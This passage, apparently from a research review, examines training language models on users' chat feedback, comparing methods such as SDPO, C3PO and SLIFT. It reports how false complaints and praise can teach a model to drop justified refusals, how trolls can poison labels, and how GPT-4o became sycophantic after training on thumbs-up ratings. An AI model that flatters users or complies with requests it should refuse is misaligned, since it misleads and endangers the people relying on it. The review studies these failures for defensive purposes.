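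The best estimate of the share of comments that are personal is 52.1%, the share that failed the filter. This covers only passages that a model had already identified as negative feedback, and it depends on how the prompt defines "personal". "Make it shorter" counts as personal, although many other readers might want a shorter answer too.

Some users change their goals partway through a session. Baumann and colleagues used a model to label the coding sessions in which this happened. It labeled 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. Each of these sessions may contain one contrary comment or several.

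Other contrary comments conflict with the model's rules. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. In some of the conversations they read, users thanked models for complying with requests that the models should have refused, and training on that praise would reinforce those answers.

Users also complain about refusals that were justified. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints while building a dataset of 186,000 labelled answers for training a reward model. When they trained a version of the model without correcting for these complaints, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test questions where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless questions where answering was right. This version had learned to favour compliance almost regardless of the request.

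That is a very large effect for about 0.3% of the data, and it may overstate the influence of these complaints. Accuracy on the refusal questions also fell to 68.3% when the researchers removed a different step, which had only added examples of satisfied users, so the score seems sensitive to small changes in the training data. But the result fits the earlier point about errors that all push in the same direction, because every one of these complaints taught the model that refusing was bad.

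None of these studies counts how many ordinary comments are false. The closest evidence is in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which examines WildChat conversations where the assistant clearly disagreed with something the user had said. When users replied, they pushed back on 19.3% of the objections that a model judge rated correct and 23.8% of those it rated incorrect.

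The overall rate was 20.5%, which implies that about 73% of the objections were correct according to the judge. Roughly seven in ten of the users who pushed back were disputing a correct objection. Pushback is also weak evidence that the assistant is wrong, since it raises the chance of that only from about 27% to about 31%.

These figures don't measure the share of false comments in ordinary logs. Huang selected conversations with open disagreement, where users had already committed to a position, and counted doubtful questions as well as false claims as "pushback". The correctness labels are also uncertain. A second model agreed with the judge's labels with a kappa of only 0.52, and by the second model's labels, users pushed back on incorrect objections nearly twice as often as on correct ones.

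Counting false comments directly requires checking both the answer and the comment, and many conversations contain little that can be checked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a review of 50 conversations in which only 12 responses contained factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, so a user who doubted them would often have been right. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. Both users could have written what the first table classes as a complaint without correction.

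Code would be a good place to start a count. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected are linked to the changes developers saved, so researchers could run many of the programs before and after a user's correction to see whether the correction fixed anything.

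## Training on users' messages as they come

A developer can train on a chat log without first deciding which messages are feedback. SDPO, for example, can treat whatever the user types next as a comment on the previous answer. Some researchers have tried this on real conversations, while others have filtered the messages, split them into parts or dropped users who seemed unreliable.

### Every follow-up as a comment

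Kleine Buening and colleagues started with WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat. Its creators had kept about 3% of the conversations, choosing those in which users seemed dissatisfied, corrected the model or asked for a revision. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations ended after the first answer. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the recent conversation, the model's answer and the user's next message.

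GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these logs. SDPO normally trains a model on answers it has just written, so the researchers used an approximation in which the student and the teacher both scored the logged answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains below don't come from copying these older models.

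They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers over a reference model's, and IFEval measures how often answers obey explicit instructions such as length limits. The hard prompts in ArenaHard are maths and coding tasks.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
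|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before SDPO | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered logs | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random logs | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before SDPO | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, filtered logs | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

With random logs, Qwen3-8B kept about half of its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly below where it started. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Two Olmo3 models, trained only on the filtered logs, gained at most 1.8 points on any test.

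The small model Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, the largest gain of the models tested, but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when a model can reliably interpret users' follow-ups. Qwen3-4B's gain shows that it did learn something from them, though perhaps more about how users like answers to look than about how to solve problems.

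The filter selected messages that looked like feedback without checking whether they were true, so the comparison is better evidence about irrelevant messages than about wrong ones. Peng and colleagues' figures for WildChat suggest that about 35,000 of the 50,000 messages in the random sample were irrelevant. If these had no effect, training on the sample would resemble training on 15,000 useful messages, which should give smaller gains but no losses. The results roughly fit this prediction.

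The direct evidence that irrelevant messages produce almost no update comes from heatmaps in which Kleine Buening and colleagues coloured each token of an answer by its advantage, for two sets of example conversations. The answers were strongly coloured when the follow-up was relevant and almost blank when it was unrelated, such as the multiplication question after the request for an email. However, the researchers chose these examples, and the paper reports no average over a random sample of real messages.

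A complete change of subject is also an easy case. Many real follow-ups are new requests on the same subject. For example, a user might ask for a sorting function and then for one that finds the median. SDPO's template presents the second message to the teacher with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt." The teacher might then favour a sorting function that also returns the median, which the user didn't ask for in the first message. A better test would train a model only on follow-ups that people had judged irrelevant. If the claim is right, the model should barely change.

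### Simulated users with fixed preferences

The same team tested whether SDPO can adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B trained on this user's replies. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The researchers updated the weights after every 16 interactions, so the 85% result took about three updates.

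In another run, the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions (for example, from concise and casual to detailed and professional), and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In a third experiment, a larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

The reversal suggests that later messages can undo a bad lesson if they contradict it. It also means that a short run of misleading messages could undo a good one. If two people with opposite preferences shared the model, each would keep reversing what the other had taught it.

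These simulated users were far more helpful than real ones. They were told to comment only on the preferences in their profile, so every message was relevant and sincere. Qwen3-8B also judged the summaries and was told to ignore factual correctness, so a drop in the model's accuracy would not have changed the win rates.

### Keeping only the rewrites that score better

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort each follow-up message in WildChat into one of four classes before training. About 55% were new requests, 36% were new attempts at the same task with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without feedback and 2% were praise. The researchers used only the new attempts with feedback.

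This classifier's input included the user's first request and the later message, but not the model's answer in between, so it couldn't determine whether a message responded to a real fault. Its definition of feedback was also broad. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then how different social classes there interpreted it. The paper counts the second question as feedback on the first answer, although it could just as well be a new question.

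Jin and colleagues also removed users with fewer than three conversations, and those with more than 100 because they were often automated. They had a language model select users who gave meaningful feedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote new answers to replace ChatGPT's. This avoided training on ChatGPT's text, but the users had been commenting on ChatGPT's answers, so some of their complaints may have been false of Llama's.

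Llama then rewrote each answer in line with the follow-up. The researchers prompted it to respect safety guidelines even if the user asked otherwise, which gives some protection against contrary feedback. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one, and treated the rewrite as the better answer. They also included a short list of the user's apparent preferences in the prompt, so that the model could link the lesson to that kind of user.

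Two filters removed unsuitable pairs. The first dropped any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. The second dropped pairs if the original was short or scored very badly, or if the rewrite scored much higher. Jin and colleagues treat a large gap in scores as a sign of an ambiguous request, but dropping pairs with a large gap may also discard rewrites that fixed a serious fault.

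The filters made a large difference. Without them, training improved the results by 2.5 points on users' held-out conversations and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. With them, the paper reports gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. (Its main tables imply 22.4 and 22.1 instead, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

Another comparison shows that little of this gain came from the comments themselves. Jin and colleagues trained a second model on answers that Llama wrote without seeing the original answer or the user's follow-up. The first column below gives the share of held-out conversations in which OpenAI's o3 preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original.

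| Training | Users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fresh answers, without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites based on the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Fresh answers gave about 70% of the gain on users' conversations and nearly all of it on the two benchmarks. The model seems to have learned mostly from the reward model's choices. The follow-ups helped mainly in conversations like those they came from, where a user's particular tastes matter.

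The researchers also trained on 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, with simulated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. People had labelled the faulty step in each solution, so these comments were much more reliable than ordinary users' complaints. The paper doesn't report results without the comments for this experiment, so here too the gain may come partly from trying again.

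### Applying a comment too widely

A user's comment can be right for the situation it was about but harmful when the model applies it elsewhere. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this too broadly will also stop using emojis in messages to friends.

Their method, C3PO, turns one such comment into a small training set with three kinds of requests. For the comment that answers to Python coding questions should contain only code, they were:

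- requests to which the comment applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python;
- similar requests to which it doesn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing;
- unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

GPT-4 wrote the first two kinds, and the third came from an existing dataset. For requests in the first group, the model wrote an answer and then revised it to follow the comment, and DPO trained it to prefer the revision. For the other two groups, it trained on its own original answers, so that its behaviour there would stay the same. The total loss is

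loss = DPO loss (comment applies) + λ₁ · imitation loss (unrelated) + λ₂ · imitation loss (similar)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on 100 comments, half their own and half written by GPT-4. The first column below shows how much better the model followed the comment where it applied (at most 1). The second shows how much the model's behaviour changed where the comment didn't apply (ideally 0).

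| Method | Comment applies | Comment doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO without the protective terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row told the model to use the comment only where relevant, but the model often used it elsewhere too. DPO without protection was the worst method on both measures. The columns aren't quite comparable because the second counts changes in either direction.

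The paper's mathematics helps to explain why DPO needs this protection. Let π⁻ be the original model's distribution over answers and π⁺ its distribution when it revises an answer to follow the comment. If DPO trains on pairs from these two distributions, its ideal result is

π(answer | request) ∝ ( π⁺ / (π⁻)^(1 − β) )^(1/β)

The constant β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. At β = 1 the result is π⁺, which is much like the target in SDPO. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point than π⁺.

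In the earlier example, a false comment lowers the probability of the correct sorting function from 0.7 to 0.2. SDPO would move the model towards 0.2, while DPO at β = 0.5 would lower the probability to about 0.03 if training reached the optimum. Real training usually stops short of that, but the formula suggests that DPO on unfiltered rewrites, as in one of Jin and colleagues' runs, could exaggerate the effect of a bad comment.

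It was easier to tell where the comments in this test applied than it is for most comments. The researchers designed each one to apply only in some contexts, which the comment often named. A real user is more likely to write "make it shorter", which leaves GPT-4 to guess where the user would want shorter answers. C3PO also assumes the comment is good advice somewhere, so it would limit where advice to call `set()` applies but would not reject it.

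### Splitting a message into parts

One message may contain a correction, a personal wish and a new request, and each should affect future answers differently. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that separates them. Several of the researchers also worked on MulFeRL.

A frozen copy of the model first splits the message into parts that each make one point, then labels each part by comparing it with the original task. Let V(x) be the set of all fully valid answers to task x, and V(x; c) the valid answers that also have the property requested in part c. In the paper's worked example, one message corrects a fact, mentions a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem.

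| Label | Criterion | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | V(x; c) = V(x): every valid answer has the property | The factual correction and the length limit |
| Spec | V(x; c) is part of V(x), but neither empty nor all of it: some valid answers have the property | The kitchen analogy |
| Null | The part names no clear property that is compatible with the task | The poem |

In principle, this criterion handles all four kinds of bad feedback. The message about the landlord is a separate request, "This could be better" names no property, and keeping the typed order conflicts with the request to sort. No valid sorting function deletes repeated numbers, so the advice to call `set()` should also get the Null label. But the model has to recognize these problems. If it shares the user's mistake, it may label false advice as a Fix, and training will then teach it to treat the mistake as a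 requirement for every user.

The model doesn't see the answer when it assigns the labels, so it can't check whether a complaint is justified. That may do little harm. If a user wrongly claims that `sorted` drops repeats, the part "keep repeated numbers" is still a real requirement of the task. The answer already meets that requirement, so training on it should change little.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the frozen model. The first, called the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts by self-distillation. Its loss is

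KL(Generalist ‖ original model that sees the Fix parts) + 0.5 · KL(Generalist ‖ original model)

The second term keeps the Generalist close to the original model. The best compromise follows from the geometric-mean result for SDPO, with two-thirds of the weight on the distribution given the comment and one-third on the original model's. If a comment raises the probability of the right answer from 0.7 to 0.95, the target is about 0.90. If a false comment lowers it to 0.2, the target is about 0.34, so the second term reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

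The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec parts. It reads the task and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement, which the Generalist adds in one revision. The Null parts provide no change to use as a training target.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 instances from WildFB, the feedback dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. About 38% of the parts were Null, 43% were Spec and 19% were Fix. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the share of held-out requests on which Peng and colleagues' reward model scored the new answer higher than the logged one.

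| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 | 77.36 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 | 75.68 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 | 77.46 |
| SLIFT | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 | 78.76 |

SDPO lowered all four scores, and also lowered them for a second model, Ministral3-14B. This contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found that SDPO improved Qwen3-8B even on random logs. The studies used different samples of WildChat and different evaluation settings. Li and colleagues also restricted SDPO to an adapter, but kept the original learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Neither paper shows which difference caused the disagreement.

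SLIFT's advantage over SDPO doesn't prove that ignoring the Null parts helped. The Generalist also leaves out the Spec parts, has the extra term in its loss and uses a learning rate ten times as high. Another difference is that its teacher is frozen, while the teacher in the SDPO run changes with the student. Hübotter and colleagues found that this kind of changing teacher made SDPO much less stable on programming problems, so the frozen teacher alone might explain a good part of the gap.

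No ablation adds only the Null parts back into training. The closest one labels each message as a whole instead of splitting it first, so a message labelled Fix brings any irrelevant parts with it. This lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 86.44 to 83.78 and its AlpacaEval score from 47.68 to 45.51. But it also mixes optional refinements with requirements, which lowers scores by itself. When the researchers split the messages and trained the Generalist on both Fix and Spec, without Null, the scores fell to 82.94 and 44.63.

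Another ablation trained the Specialist only on cases where an answer needed refinement. The IFEval score fell to 72.18, below the original model's 82.55, probably because the Specialist kept adding things to answers that already followed the instructions.

Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, classified 500 parts from each group in WildFB as a check on the labels. Its classifications matched 84% of the Fix labels, 83% of the Spec labels and 85% of the Null labels. It classified 62 of the 500 Null parts as usable and 22 of the 500 Fix parts as unusable. It was given only the task and the part, not the answer, so its classifications don't show how often users' complaints about the answers were true.

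SLIFT produced larger gains with simulated users. On MemoryBench, where a language model writes the feedback, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 49.17 to 55.85. Qwen3.7-Max rated 97% of the first comments in these training logs as fully usable, meaning relevant, specific, informative about the problem and possible to act on. The figure for WildFB was 50%, and only 54% after the researchers matched the types of task. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain from real ones.

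### Unreliable and hostile users

Splitting and filtering messages ignores who sent them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* tested whether a user's other contributions can show that one of their labels is false. The task was to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the simulated users were helpers who labelled correctly, and half were trolls.

The filters divide the data into several parts and compare the users' labels in each part with the predictions of a classifier trained on the other parts. One filter removes every label that differs from the classifier's prediction. Another removes all the data from users whose labels differ too often. A third removes all the data from the worst users and only the differing labels from everyone else. The table shows the error rate of a classifier trained on the remaining data, for trolls who gave the opposite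 label 80% of the time and for the type of troll that was hardest to filter.

| What the filter removes | Trolls who usually reverse the label | Hardest type of troll |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the troll data | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. When everyone was honest, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. Against the hardest type of troll, the classifier did worse with any of the three filters than with none. The paper suggests that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the messages these trolls sent, so the classifier had nothing to compare them with.

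This approach is harder to apply to written comments, because a comment rarely has a simple opposite that a classifier can predict. A developer could instead have a critic check each comment and record how often each user is right. Jin and colleagues group conversations by user, but they use the history to infer each user's preferences, not to estimate reliability.

This kind of filter also depends on most of the data being correct. If a misconception is common enough, the classifier will learn it, and its predictions will contradict users who know better. The filter could then classify an expert who often corrects the misconception as a troll.

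SDPO has no such filter, and its creators acknowledge that it can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model that keeps adapting to them. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback, but they don't test this.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Users can also push a model in a bad direction without meaning any harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

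The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case is only indirect evidence about training on written comments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

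OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

Written follow-ups could have a similar bias. A user with a false belief may thank a model for agreeing and argue with one that doesn't, and training on either message would teach the model to agree. If a developer then judged the new model by how users reacted to it, the test would favour the same answers as the training.
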